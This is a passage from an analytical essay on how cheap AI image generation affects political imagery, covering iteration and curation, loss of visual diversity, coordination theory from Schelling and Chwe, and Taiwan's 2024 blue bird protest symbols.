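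This objection holds for influence over strangers, but not for all of political life. A picture for a neighbourhood group chat or a handmade placard needs only a few dozen viewers, who are already paying attention. The Pixiv figures also show that AI images can hold viewers' interest once they have an audience, but they don't show that newcomers gain that audience on equal terms. A newcomer who posts one picture has to compete with others who post hundreds.

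Another criticism is about ownership. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022) argues that "under the garb of democratization of art" companies charge for models built from artists' work and take money that would have gone to the artists. At the time, DALL·E cost $15 for 115 attempts, or 13 cents each. Most people can now make images for free, so the charges matter much less to users. But companies still control the tools for anyone who doesn't run an open-weight model at home, so a movement that relies on a company's free tool has no say over it.

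Developers trained early models on huge numbers of pictures without asking the people who made them. Lower prices don't answer the complaint about consent, and may make it worse, since a free substitute takes more paid work from artists than an expensive one. One reply, similar to Ervik's, is that artists have always learned from one another and that memes consist of borrowing. This is much more persuasive for a film studio's famous character than for a freelance illustrator who makes her living from her own style, and who gave up something for the public's benefit without being asked or paid.

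Compensation could narrow this disagreement. When the stock-image company Shutterstock began selling OpenAI's images in 2022, it announced a fund to pay artists whose work had helped train the model. Goldberg and Lam find that AI images replace some human-made ones but also give buyers more variety, and they say this may support some payment to the owners of training images. They did not try to determine whether the gains to buyers and new sellers outweigh the losses to artists. Payment would not satisfy artists who wanted the right to refuse.

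The last objection is that image generators aren't equally easy for everyone to use. In *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Groote and Riccio (2026) watched ten artists of seven nationalities use Stable Diffusion 3. Each artist described a picture they expected the model to get wrong, then tried up to ten times to generate it while thinking aloud.

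The model's defaults often produced images the artists didn't want. One artist asked for a realistic Japanese girl in a kimono and got an anime drawing. Replacing "kimono" with "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" fixed the style, but the artist thought the girl now looked Chinese or Vietnamese. Another artist asked for a female AI researcher and got polished white women. When she specified that the researcher was Japanese, the setting changed from a bright office to one where it was dark outside, and she linked the change to a stereotype about overwork. De Groote and Riccio use the term "secondary bias" for cases where correcting one stereotype leads to another.

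A third artist asked for a tired café owner at the end of a long shift. The model tended to show blonde women smiling and posing, and Gambian or Latin American women unsmiling and hard at work. An artist who wanted a gay man with an ordinary body kept getting muscular or undressed figures, even after asking for other body types. In each case, someone who wanted what the model produced by default could have stopped after the first attempt.

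The study shows that the extra work exists but not how common it is, because the artists deliberately chose difficult subjects and there was no comparison group making easier pictures. The website they used started afresh with every new instruction, whereas current tools let people edit an existing picture, which should make some of these problems quicker to fix. Further attempts cost almost nothing, so the burden is mainly time and irritation.

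That burden would fall unevenly on political groups. A Māori land campaign that wants to show its own members would face much more of it than a movement whose emblem is a bird. One artist in the study found that the word "Maori" produced images of women with bare shoulders and very little clothing.

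## Making many versions and choosing among them

De Groote and Riccio watched artists who had up to ten attempts at each picture. Most people have no such limit, and if they use the extra attempts well, cheap generation could make political images better as well as more numerous. Chang and Weener call this "rapid iteration" in their preprint, but they can't test it with their data, which include only what people posted and not the versions they discarded.

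### From prompt to post and back

Suppose a tenants' group wants a cartoon about a landlord who won't repair a roof. A member asks an image generator for a fox in a suit holding an umbrella indoors while rain falls on a family. She can request several versions at once, although OpenAI's developer interface returns only one by default. She picks the most promising and edits it by typing an instruction ("make the fox look smug") or supplying a reference image, such as a photograph of the building. She keeps editing until she is satisfied, then adds a caption and posts the picture. If people misread the joke or ignore it, she can revise the picture and post it again.

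*The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2024) compares generating images to a conversation, in which a person types a prompt, looks at the result and adapts the prompt. Roland Meyer's essay *Platform Realism* compares a prompt to a search command that narrows down a huge range of possible pictures. The search comparison suits the first few attempts, when each new picture may be better or worse in every respect, while the conversation comparison suits editing, when the maker wants to keep most of the picture.

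Editing an image doesn't always preserve what was already in it. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026) describes groups who imagined future cities while facilitators turned their discussions into prompts. As the facilitators updated the images, some earlier elements shrank or disappeared, and the model sometimes added things nobody had proposed. Makers therefore often need to return to an earlier version. *PromptMap* (2025) reports that users did this frequently but struggled to find the right one in a long list of prompts and pictures.

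### Choosing as a separate job

An illustrator makes hundreds of small choices while drawing. Someone using a generator can skip most of them and choose among finished pictures instead. Chang and colleagues therefore describe creation and curation as "distinct stages". One person may do both, or a volunteer may generate 50 pictures and a colleague may pick one. Someone may also post a picture that a stranger generated.

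Curation can change what a picture means. The tenants' fox becomes an accusation if they caption it with the landlord's name, but a joke about the weather if they add a line about British summers. Chang and colleagues argue that a political meme spreads when a particular community can understand it, and that people, rather than image models, adapt it to that community. *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) also distinguishes between curating single images and curating portfolios. A campaign has to do both, since a picture that works alone may clash with the campaign's other material.

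The evidence on how people choose among generated images is indirect. Chang and colleagues found that real faces in Instagram posts about the 2024 US election looked around 5% angrier than AI-generated ones. People may have picked the happier faces, but the researchers acknowledge that the models may have produced happier faces in the first place. They also measured emotion with software trained only on real faces. A better test would compare the pictures people posted with the ones they rejected from the same prompts.

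### When to stop

Economists have a simple rule for deciding when to stop searching, and it applies well to repeated attempts at a picture. Suppose the quality of each attempt is random and every attempt costs the same amount, *c*. The maker should continue until she gets a picture whose quality is above a threshold, *z*, which satisfies:

expected gain above z from one more try = c

In symbols, this is E[max(X − z, 0)] = c, where X is the quality of the next picture. A picture worse than *z* counts as no gain, because she can keep the one she already has. On average, another attempt adds more than it costs until her best picture reaches *z*.

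In the table, quality is assumed to follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and cost is in the same units.

| Cost per try (c) | Threshold (z) | Pictures above the threshold | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.94 | 2.6% | 38 |
| 0.001 | 2.72 | 0.33% | 304 |

The first tenfold cut in cost raises the threshold by 1.04 standard deviations and adds about 33 tries. The second raises it by only 0.78 standard deviations and adds about 266 tries. Returns diminish because most new pictures can't beat the best one so far, which is already unusually good. Cheaper attempts lead to better pictures, but the number of rejects grows much faster than the quality.

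The maker also has to look at each picture. Ten seconds of looking, at $20 an hour, costs 5.6 cents, and generating a medium-quality image costs 1.3 cents, so each try costs 6.9 cents. If she would pay $6.90 for an improvement of one standard deviation, *c* is about 0.01 and she should expect to make 38 pictures. When images are this cheap, saving time on looking raises that number more than cutting the price does. Free generation would raise it only to 46, while judging each picture in two seconds, with generation still at 1.3 cents, would raise it to 97.

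People in studies usually stop much sooner. In *Twin Co-Adaptive Dialogue for Progressive Image Generation* (2025), 20 people used an experimental system in about 600 sessions and most often needed four rounds to get a satisfactory picture. In *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), people with little or no experience of image generators averaged 3.5 rounds when using prompts alone, and nobody went beyond nine. Some gave up because they couldn't get the model to produce what they meant. One wanted separate pictures of different doctors but kept getting crowds of doctors.

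These numbers may understate how hard a motivated person would try. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) notes that participants without proper incentives may accept the first AI suggestion to finish quickly. Meyer writes that a satisfactory picture almost always takes dozens of variations. Four rounds could include a dozen or more pictures if each round returns several, so that figure is closer to Meyer's than it seems.

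The rule also depends on the maker knowing how good the pictures are likely to be and not getting better at prompting. A beginner doesn't know the model's limits or the best wording, so her first few attempts are also practice. Oppenlaender points out that users have to relearn some of this skill with each new version of a model.

### Letting software or an audience choose

Software can reduce the number of pictures a person has to look at. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), researchers generated 20 images for each prompt and had a program keep the four least alike. The program used CLIP, a model that represents pictures as lists of numbers, to measure how similar each pair was. It first kept the picture with the lowest average similarity to the others. Then, one at a time, it added the picture least similar to its closest match among those already kept.

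At the prices above, generating 20 pictures and looking at all of them would cost $1.37. Looking at only the selected four would cut the total to 48 cents, including the cost of generating all 20. But the program selects for difference rather than quality. It might keep a fox with three arms because no other picture looks like it, and discard the funniest picture because it resembles another.

A tool can also vary the candidates before the user sees them. *POET* (2025) tested software that automatically expands a prompt in different directions. People using it reached a satisfactory result in 0.85 fewer rounds on average and rated their images 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. The reduction in rounds is modest, but each round takes the user's attention, which is scarcer than the capacity to generate images.

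Another option is to post several versions and see which one people share most. Small accounts can't learn much this way. Suppose 1% of viewers repost one version and 1.2% repost another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about 43,000 views. A national campaign could buy that many, but any differences the tenants' group saw would mostly be due to chance. Even a large count can mislead if the platform shows the versions to different kinds of people.

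There is little public evidence that political groups refine AI images through such tests. Neither Chang and Weener nor Chang and colleagues followed successive versions of one maker's picture. Live testing is plausible for organisations that already test their advertisements, but it seems less likely to improve the average volunteer's cartoon.

### Similar pictures from the same prompt

More attempts help only if the results differ. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) report that two fast models, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, produced "surprisingly little visual variation" when given the same prompt repeatedly, even though the random starting noise was different each time.

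Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, traced this sameness to the early steps of generation. They averaged the model's internal features, the numbers that represent the unfinished picture, across the whole image. This average quickly became almost the same whatever the starting noise, which limited how much the later steps could vary. Weakening the average in the early steps produced more varied pictures with very little extra computing, so developers can at least partly fix the problem.

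Faster generation can reduce variety further. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) explains that models trained to generate a picture in only a few steps may respond less to the starting noise. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) cites a comparison in which newer models were more realistic and consistent but less diverse than older ones. Reduced variety may therefore offset part of what users gain from faster, better models.

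Under the stopping rule, halving the variation in picture quality would reduce the number of worthwhile tries in the earlier example from 38 to about 21. The tenants would usually do better to change the fox to a vulture than to request 20 more pictures of the fox.

### A loop with nobody choosing

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested what happens when AI models keep reworking a picture by themselves. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew a picture from a prompt. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. The researchers ran 100 deliberately varied starting prompts at each of seven temperature settings, which control how random LLaVA's wording is, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

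The pictures soon lost their original subjects. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. The researchers measured the change in meaning with cosine distance, which is 0 for descriptions with the same meaning and higher for less similar ones. The average distance from the start levelled off at about 0.85 to 0.87, depending on the temperature. The amount of change between rounds stabilized after about 20 rounds.

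The researchers grouped the 700 final descriptions by similarity and found 12 common motifs, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. They call the result "visual elevator music". Their claim that all the runs reached "nearly identical visuals" goes too far, since the 12 groups also include sports, food and city streets at night. The number 12 is somewhat uncertain, because they chose it with a rule of thumb for when adding more groups stops being useful.

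The researchers also tried every pairing of four image generators with four describing models, running each pairing 40 times for 100 rounds. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the meaning changed per round, and the choice of image generator only 0.2%. The result is therefore less relevant to ordinary users, who don't normally replace their prompt with a machine's caption of the last picture.

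More importantly, no person was choosing among the pictures. After the first round, neither model had access to the original prompt, so neither could correct pictures that had drifted from it. A tenant choosing among versions of her fox would notice if one showed a lighthouse instead. The experiment is better evidence about fully automated content production, where a program might rework thousands of pictures without anyone checking them.

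*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) ran a similar loop and found that the similarity between consecutive images generally rose above 0.75 from the second round. This supports the finding that such loops settle quickly, but it doesn't establish that different starting points lead to the same few motifs.

### Platform realism

Meyer explains more broadly why AI pictures look alike. He uses Jacob Birken's term "platform realism" for a generic style that developers optimise to match written descriptions, customers' expectations and existing images. Pictures in this style are easy to describe and look coherent. They also have what Meyer calls "pastness", a vaguely familiar look borrowed from older photographs, films and games.

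Part of his explanation is about who decides what looks good. Developers of early models, including Stable Diffusion, filtered their training images with a neural network that predicted how people would rate a picture. That network was trained mainly on ratings from a group on the chat service Discord and from a photography contest website. As far as investigators could tell, the raters were few, mostly male and mostly from the US and Europe. The highest-scoring images included watercolours of exotic streets and portraits of young white women.

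Meyer argues that users then reinforce this taste. Midjourney, for example, can record which pictures its customers enlarge, share and like, and use this data to improve its next model. If it does, these customers' choices gradually affect what everyone else gets by default.

The filtering is better documented than the feedback. Meyer's main example of feedback is what Midjourney produced for the prompt "family". His pictures from March 2023 showed more ethnic diversity than those from June, and he infers that customers had disliked the diversity. But a few pictures from one prompt can't establish why Midjourney changed its model.

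Meyer's account also explains style better than subject matter. He attributes the appeal of many viral AI images to unlikely combinations, such as the pope in a designer puffer jacket. Political jokes often rely on such combinations too. A picture of a toad in a suit may have the same glossy finish as thousands of other AI pictures and still convey a specific accusation.

The makers have to supply that specificity. A model's training data ends at a certain date and won't include this week's scandal, so someone has to describe the scandal or provide a picture. A person who asks only for "a corrupt politician" will probably get a stock character.

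### What happens when people choose and edit

People can also favour the ordinary when choosing among versions. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people grids of eight posters ranging from very sparse to very busy. Participants named one of the two middle designs as their favourite 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Chen and Jiao suggest that people unconsciously average the whole grid and tend to choose designs close to that average.

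However, people may simply like moderately detailed posters. A stronger test would put the same poster in the middle of one grid and at the edge of another. Chen and Jiao also report that participants chose a middle poster less often, 34% of the time, when all the posters were similar. But that comparison is weak, because those grids had four central posters and the researchers counted only two. The researchers also made the posters by hand to control how much they varied.

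Evidence from real users suggests that people slow the drift towards stock images. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) studied 130,882 images from 368 "remix parties" on Artbreeder, a site where users combine and alter one another's AI pictures. Each party began with a single image, and the paper reports that pictures became simpler and converged on common themes, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture.

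The effects were tiny. A picture posted one standard deviation later in a party was only 0.01 standard deviations less novel, or unusual compared with other images on the site. Pictures more steps removed from the original were slightly *more* complex. The choice of source image mattered far more, since a source one standard deviation more novel led to a result 0.46 standard deviations more novel. Combining dissimilar sources also helped a little. The site told users to add their own twist, so people without that instruction might drift faster.

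Artbreeder users also tended to like and remix different pictures. A picture one standard deviation more novel received about 4% more likes but about 1% fewer remixes. More complex pictures received about 7% fewer remixes. Youngblood and colleagues suggest that simple pictures are easier to modify, though their model explained only 9% of the variation in remixes. A political group that wants others to adapt its cartoon might therefore do better with a simple one, even if a more elaborate version gets more likes.

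Experiments that compare people working with and without AI show a clearer loss of variety. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises a study in which people designed something using Midjourney, Google Image Search or no aid. The Midjourney users produced less varied and less original designs, often because they imitated parts of the AI pictures. This is a problem at the start of the loop, because a maker who has already seen a polished picture of a fox may never think of using a vulture instead.

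Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, examined how such losses grow as more people use the same AI. They define collective diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random:

diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B

Here *x* is the share of people using AI. *H* is the average difference between two works made without AI, *A* is the difference between two made with it, and *B* is the difference between one of each. If *H* and *B* are both 0.6 and *A* is 0.3, diversity falls from 0.6 to only 0.525 when half the people use AI, but to 0.3 when everyone does. Use of a shared tool could therefore spread through a community for some time before people noticed much sameness.

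People in the experiment wrote short stories and scientific hypotheses. Diversity fell most when the final work was an unedited AI answer. It fell less when people edited an AI draft or wrote a draft for the AI to finish, but it was still lower than when people worked alone. Using several models or giving people more control over the ideas also reduced the loss. The tasks involved text, so the effect may differ in size for pictures, but the formula applies to both.

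AI can increase the number of unusual pictures even if, as Zhou and Lee found, its users' art becomes less novel on average. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a later study of the same art platform, in which AI-assisted creators contributed a larger amount of novel work in total because they produced much more. For example, if 10 of 100 pictures are unusual, and AI doubles output but cuts that share to 7%, there will be 14 unusual pictures. There will also be 186 ordinary ones instead of 90, so someone has to look through more pictures to find each unusual one.

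## How an image becomes a coordinating symbol

A picture can get many likes without becoming a symbol. A protester who pins a blue bird to her jacket needs strangers on the street to know what it means, and she needs to be fairly sure that they do. Her choice therefore depends more on which picture she expects other people to use than on which one she likes best.

### Choosing what others will choose

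The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of such choices in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) imagines a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have not agreed where to meet. He can't simply predict where she will go, because her choice depends on where she expects him to go. They need what Schelling called a focal point, a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

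Schelling tried coordination puzzles on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. When people had to name heads or tails and won a prize if they matched their partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet someone in New York City without arranging a place, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Schelling noted that this might reflect where his respondents lived, since New Haven is on a railway line to that station. People from elsewhere might have chosen a different place, so a focal point works only for people who share some background.

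The image also has to be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. The house would lose this advantage if it weren't the only one. On a map with three equally prominent houses, two people who both head for a house have only a one in three chance of meeting. By the same reasoning, a flood of AI-generated animals might lead protesters to rally around the one sign that isn't an animal.

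Extra information can also obscure a good solution. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without talking, and most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people split it equally. A movement whose supporters see dozens of clever new emblems may likewise fall back on a cruder symbol that everyone already knows, such as the national flag.

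People can coordinate on one option even if they prefer different ones. In one version of the coin puzzle, if both players chose heads, one got $3 and the other $2, and if both chose tails, the amounts were reversed. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 players who would get more from heads and 15 of the 22 who would get more from tails. Similarly, the factions of a movement can accept an emblem that none of them would have designed if each expects the others to use it.

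Schelling thought that finding a focal point took imagination more than logic, and compared it to "puns and anagrams" rather than chess. An image generator can produce many candidate symbols, but it can't identify which one a user's allies will find obvious.

### Counting the matches

Suppose each supporter uses one symbol, and a share *s*ᵢ of them use symbol *i*. Two supporters picked at random both use that symbol with probability *s*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ. Adding up all *n* symbols gives the chance that the two match:

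probability of a match = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Goldberg and Lam used this sum, with percentages instead of fractions, to measure how concentrated stock-image sales were. In Schelling's coin puzzle, the sum is about 0.76, compared with 0.50 if everyone had chosen at random.

| Symbols in use | Chance that two supporters match |
|---|---|
| 10 with equal shares | 0.10 |
| 100 with equal shares | 0.01 |
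| One with 70%, 9 sharing the rest | 0.50 |
| One with 70%, 99 sharing the rest | 0.49 |

Extra symbols do the most harm when a movement hasn't yet settled on one. Going from 10 equal symbols to 100 cuts the chance of a match by 90%. Once a leading symbol has 70% of supporters, adding 90 more minor rivals makes almost no difference unless they take supporters from it. If the leader's share fell to 50%, with nine rivals sharing the rest, the chance of a match would drop to about 0.28.

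The result also depends on what people count as the same symbol. Suppose ten pictures each have a tenth of a movement's supporters, and seven of them show blue birds in different styles. If supporters see ten unrelated pictures, the chance of a match is 0.10. If they recognise all seven birds as one emblem, it rises to 0.52. The same generated images can therefore help or hurt coordination. When people recognise them as versions of one symbol, the variety makes that symbol more familiar and lets people adapt it to their own town or joke. Otherwise, the images become rival symbols and divide people who might have shared one.

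The formula doesn't account for protesters who carry two signs, or for groups such as students and farmers who can have separate emblems without conflict. It also treats people's choices as fixed, although Schelling's respondents were trying to match each other and did much better than chance. When people try to match, they favour whichever symbol gets ahead early.

### Knowing that others know

Schelling's respondents risked nothing by guessing wrong, but protesters may risk arrest. Chwe (2001) explains in *Rational Ritual* that a person may want to march only if enough others do to make repression unlikely. Before she joins, she has to receive the call to march and also know that others received it, that they know she received it, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

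In Chwe's example, two colleagues, a man and a woman, have become separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to invite them both for a drink, and each wants to get off only if the other does. If the man hears the shout but can't tell whether the woman did, he stays on. He may stay on even if he sees her look up, because she may not know that he heard it and so may stay on herself.

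Chwe argues that people can act on common knowledge without thinking through endless layers of "she knows that he knows". They learn which situations normally produce it, such as eye contact, and act accordingly, much as drivers stop at a red light without working out what other drivers expect. Some versions of the theory also require only a strong belief at each layer, such as 90% confidence.

This account explains why it matters where people see a picture, as well as how many see it. Chwe found that advertisers paid more per viewer for slots on popular television programmes, especially for products that people want more when others have them. Someone who sees an advertisement during the Super Bowl knows that millions of others are seeing it too, whereas someone who sees a blue bird in a personalised feed doesn't know whether her neighbour's feed contains one. She can learn something about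 the size of the audience from a visible count of reposts, and much more from a street full of people holding blue birds.

News travels slowly through a group of close friends who mostly know each other, but each member can be fairly sure what the rest have heard. A post on Threads may reach many more people, but most of them are strangers to one another, so each may be less certain who else saw it.

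Simple pictures also help. Chwe compares newspaper advertisements for two 1975 films. The *Jaws* advertisement showed a huge shark about to eat a swimmer, and the *Nashville* advertisement showed 24 characters arranged like patches on a denim jacket. Anyone who saw the shark could assume that others had noticed it too, while viewers of the jacket might each have remembered a different face. Image generators produce crowded, detailed scenes as easily as simple ones, so their users may have to resist adding detail.

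Personalised images pose a bigger problem for coordination. Chang and colleagues describe "generative memesis", in which AI makes a new visual for each occasion. This could suit a message meant to persuade one voter, but if every supporter receives a different image, none of them can assume that the others have seen hers. Chwe cites a similar worry about advertising, that finely targeted media create "the electronic equivalents of gated communities".

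People can also coordinate through history, without a new picture. From 1982, the Nikolai Church in Leipzig, East Germany, held peace prayers every Monday at five o'clock. For years the demonstrations that followed drew fewer than 1,000 people. In October 1989, as many as 325,000 came, without anyone having to announce a time and place. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that a made-up precedent can work too. Two people separated on the subway might both go to Charles Street because one had told the other a story in which people met there, even if neither believed it. People could coordinate equally well around an AI picture of something that never happened, as long as they all knew the picture.

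### What a free image shows about commitment

Potential protesters want to know both whether their allies recognise the same symbol and whether they will turn up. An act that takes effort, money or personal risk is better evidence that they will turn up than an easy one, because people who don't care much usually won't bother with it.

Suppose 20% of a group's online followers would join a march, and all of them post a picture supporting it. If making a picture takes an evening, perhaps 5% of the other followers would post one too, and about 83% of the people who posted would march. If making a picture takes ten seconds and half of the other followers post one, only about 33% of the people who posted would march. The same number of people march in both cases, but there are two and a half times as many pictures in the second, so followers who didn't allow for this would expect far too big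 a crowd.

These percentages are illustrative, and the real effect is probably smaller. Reposting someone else's picture took almost no effort even before image generators existed, so it never showed much commitment. AI weakens only the evidence that making an original picture used to provide. The effort of making an image also matters less than the danger of posting it. A government employee who criticises her minister under her own name takes the same risk whether she drew the cartoon or generated it. People who use a symbol only to recognise each other don't have to prove anything with it, just as Schelling's couple don't have to prove that they want to find each other.

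Cheap production could also weaken symbols through overuse. An essay on Subpixel Space, written before image generators were in wide use, argues that free distribution and cheaper tools reduce the value of new visual styles. Its example is the cover of a 2016 album by the musician Jacques Greene. Other designers copied it for increasingly large audiences over about six months, until the style no longer set anyone apart.

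This is a serious problem for a designer selling novelty or a subculture that wants to keep outsiders out, but much less so for a protest movement, whose emblem becomes more useful as it becomes more common. Wide use does make the emblem weaker evidence of commitment, so supporters may need to do something more demanding, such as standing outside a parliament in heavy rain, to convince each other that they are serious.

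### How the blue bird became an emblem

Taiwan's 2024 protest movement drew its largest crowd before it had a name or a blue bird symbol. *In the Shadow of the Sunflowers* (Hioe, 2024) reports that several hundred people demonstrated outside the legislature on 17 May and that organisers claimed more than 100,000 on 24 May. The name became established only just before the next major protest, on 28 May. AI-generated blue birds therefore can't explain how the movement grew to that size.

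Until then, protesters borrowed older symbols. Sunflowers were common from 21 May, recalling the Sunflower Movement of 2014, in which students occupied the legislature for about three weeks over a trade agreement with China. On 24 May people also handed out lilies, a reference to the Wild Lily Movement of 1990. Everyone in the crowd could expect the others to know what these flowers meant, which is the advantage Chwe attributes to history.

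The new name came from an attempt to avoid social media censorship. According to Ketagalan Media's *Civil Action in Taiwan from the Sunflowers to the Bluebirds* (2024), some users feared that Facebook would filter posts calling people to the legislature, so they replaced its name, "Legislative Yuan", with "Qingdao East Road". Then they worried that "Qingdao" might be filtered too and switched to *qīngniǎo*, "blue bird". 青島 (Qingdao) and 青鳥 (blue bird) look even more alike than they sound.

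A code like this has to be obscure enough to pass a filter but clear enough for allies to understand. Chwe mentions a much older example, the spirituals in which enslaved Americans sang publicly of "Canaan" to mean the North and freedom. In Taipei, the street name made the code easy to solve for anyone who knew where the protests were.

No leader or organisation chose the name. Taiwan Insight's *More than the China Factor* (2024) reports that several groups ran the protests and deliberately avoided presenting any of them as the host, and that a hashtag with the new name emerged anonymously on Threads. Taiwan's young protesters solved their coordination problem much as Schelling's respondents did, by finding an answer that enough people thought others would find obvious.

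In an account of the protest site for the online magazine New Bloom, Hioe (2024) describes "a flood of bluebird artworks" after the movement had its name. Some artists drew North American bluebirds, and many drew the Taiwan blue magpie, which lives only in Taiwan. This variety seems to have done no harm, presumably because people knew from the name what every blue bird meant.

Other protest material also varied around a fixed core. One popular target was Huang Kuo-chang, a Sunflower Movement leader turned opposition legislator whom many protesters considered a turncoat. Protesters built mock Buddhist memorials to him and wrote a poem in the style of a sutra, which other people turned into more than 40 songs, including heavy metal and K-pop versions. Anyone who knew the original could enjoy the new versions, so each one helped the joke last rather than competing with it.

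Many placards came from shared online templates. The main organiser gave out QR codes that let people print banners at 7-Eleven shops. The templates and codes helped people without drawing skills take part, as Chang and Weener expect image generators to do, and ensured that many people carried the same design. Other signs referred to manga and popular music. Taiwan Insight's *Manga?* (2024) reports that they drew a knowing smile or a laugh from people who recognised the source. Such signs probably worked best within groups of fans.

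Ketagalan Media credits AI with helping citizens produce a larger variety of designs, but gives no count and no example of a design that depended on it. Taiwanese movements could find symbols and fill the streets with art long before AI made images nearly free. In 2014, the Sunflower Movement, whose organisers claimed a peak crowd of 500,000, had an emblem recognised across the country, and its supporters covered the protest site with caricatures and drawings, often on cardboard from food deliveries.

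### Symbols in the Threads posts

Chang and Weener assembled the largest body of evidence on the movement's images, a set of 62,321 Threads posts and 21,572 images covering May 2024 to June 2025. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label each post and image. Among other things, the labels recorded whether a picture was real or AI-made, which party it supported or attacked, and whether it contained animals.

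They list ten animal and plant symbols. In the table, DPP stands for the Democratic Progressive Party, the president's party. KMT stands for the Kuomintang and TPP for the smaller Taiwan People's Party, two opposition parties that acted together in the legislature.

| Symbol | Where its meaning came from | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Blue bird | Pun on Qingdao | Pro-DPP |
| Winter deer | *Dōnglù*, which sounds like "East Road" | Pro-DPP |
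| Whale | *Jīngdǎo*, "whale island", another pun on Qingdao | Pro-DPP |
| Black bear | Established emblem of Taiwanese identity | Pro-DPP |
| Blue eagle | KMT supporters, as "eagles eating blue birds" | Pro-KMT |
| Little grass | TPP supporters, from a popular song | Pro-TPP |
| Goblin | Sexual harassment scandals | Anti-DPP |
| Toad | Support for martial law in South Korea | Anti-DPP |
| "Lai toad" | Pun on the surname of President Lai Ching-te | Anti-DPP |
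| Roast duck | Association with Chinese identity | Anti-KMT |

Four of the ten symbols are puns, and the others came from a song, a scandal, a news story, a rival's emblem or an existing association. Image models helped people draw the symbols, but the meanings came from language and events. For example, Ketagalan Media found the winter deer's political message unclear but thought the pun funny and easy to remember, and some people soon began calling the protests the "blue birds and winter deers action". The AI-generated bird-deer hybrid makes sense only to people who recognize the pun on the street name.

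Once the blue bird was widely known, opponents could use it too, by showing an eagle eating it. Politicians on the movement's side may also have borrowed it. When DPP legislators threw paper planes at the speaker's podium, Ketagalan Media suggested that the planes could stand for the bird and link the chamber to the crowd outside, but the legislators may have had other reasons for throwing them.

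The study can't show how supporters came to favor the blue bird over other symbols. Chang and Weener searched for a single keyword, *qīngniǎo* ("blue bird"), so every post they collected contained that term. They would have missed most posts about sunflowers or lilies, as well as much of the discussion before the crowd gathered on 24 May. A toad or goblin appears in the sample only if the post also mentioned blue birds. The matching formula requires each symbol's share among all supporters, which can't be calculated from this sample. A better sample would include every post about the legislature's reforms from the first day of the protests, whatever symbol it used.

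### What people viewed and what they reposted

Photographs of people received the largest share of views, likes and reposts, split about evenly between pictures of protest crowds and other pictures of people. The other pictures drew far more replies, probably because many showed legislators whom users wanted to argue about.

Images that weren't photographs accounted for a noticeably larger share of reposts than of views. Chang and Weener conclude that people used them to mobilise others and share information. They also describe AI-generated imagery as a means of mobilising people, with blue birds, winter deer and whales serving as shorthand that made it easier to take part.

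That second step goes beyond the evidence. The category of "non-photograph visuals" can also include maps, logos, infographics and hand-drawn cartoons. People have an obvious reason to repost a map showing the time and place of a rally, and such maps could account for much of the difference. The paper mentions a "large amount" of AI-made animal and plant imagery but gives no count. Its accuracy table gives 91.9% for the four broad visual categories and 95.2% for recognising photographs, but leaves out the label for real or AI-made pictures. GPT-4o could easily have mislabelled some polished digital drawings as AI images, or the reverse.

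Chang and Weener could test their claim with their existing data. They could check the AI label by hand on a sample of images, then compare AI-made and human-made drawings of the same symbol in posts that made similar requests. If people reposted both equally often, the symbol would matter rather than how the image was made. The comparison still wouldn't cover the people who made the images, their costs or the drafts they discarded.

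The text of the posts also seems to have affected how people responded. Commemorative posts, which marked anniversaries of the protests or recalled the Sunflower Movement, averaged about 524 likes, more than any other type. Personal testimony averaged 354 and calls to action 311. Humour and satire, a separate category, didn't reach the top five. A few very popular posts can greatly raise an average, so the exact ranking may not mean much. Still, the results fit Chwe's view that a shared past helps people coordinate, and they count against the idea that funny pictures were the movement's main asset.

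Chang and Weener report that posts attacking the KMT received 45% more reposts than posts attacking the DPP, but later restate this as 45% fewer reposts for posts attacking the DPP. The second figure should be about 31%, because 1 ÷ 1.45 is about 0.69.

Anti-DPP posts may have received 28% more views than anti-KMT posts because there were more of them, rather than because Threads favoured attacks on the DPP, as the paper suggests. The paper finds the gap striking because it treats the two kinds of post as about equally common. But anti-DPP posts made up 14.3% of the posts and anti-KMT posts 10.6%, a difference of 35%. If the 28% compares total views, as the paper's wording implies, the average anti-DPP post received about 5% fewer views than the average anti-KMT post.

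The difference in reposts is harder to explain away. Anti-KMT posts got 45% more reposts from fewer views, or about 86% more reposts per view. Earlier research had found that DPP supporters were especially active on Threads, so the difference may be due more to who was using the site than to how good the posts were.

### Cute attacks

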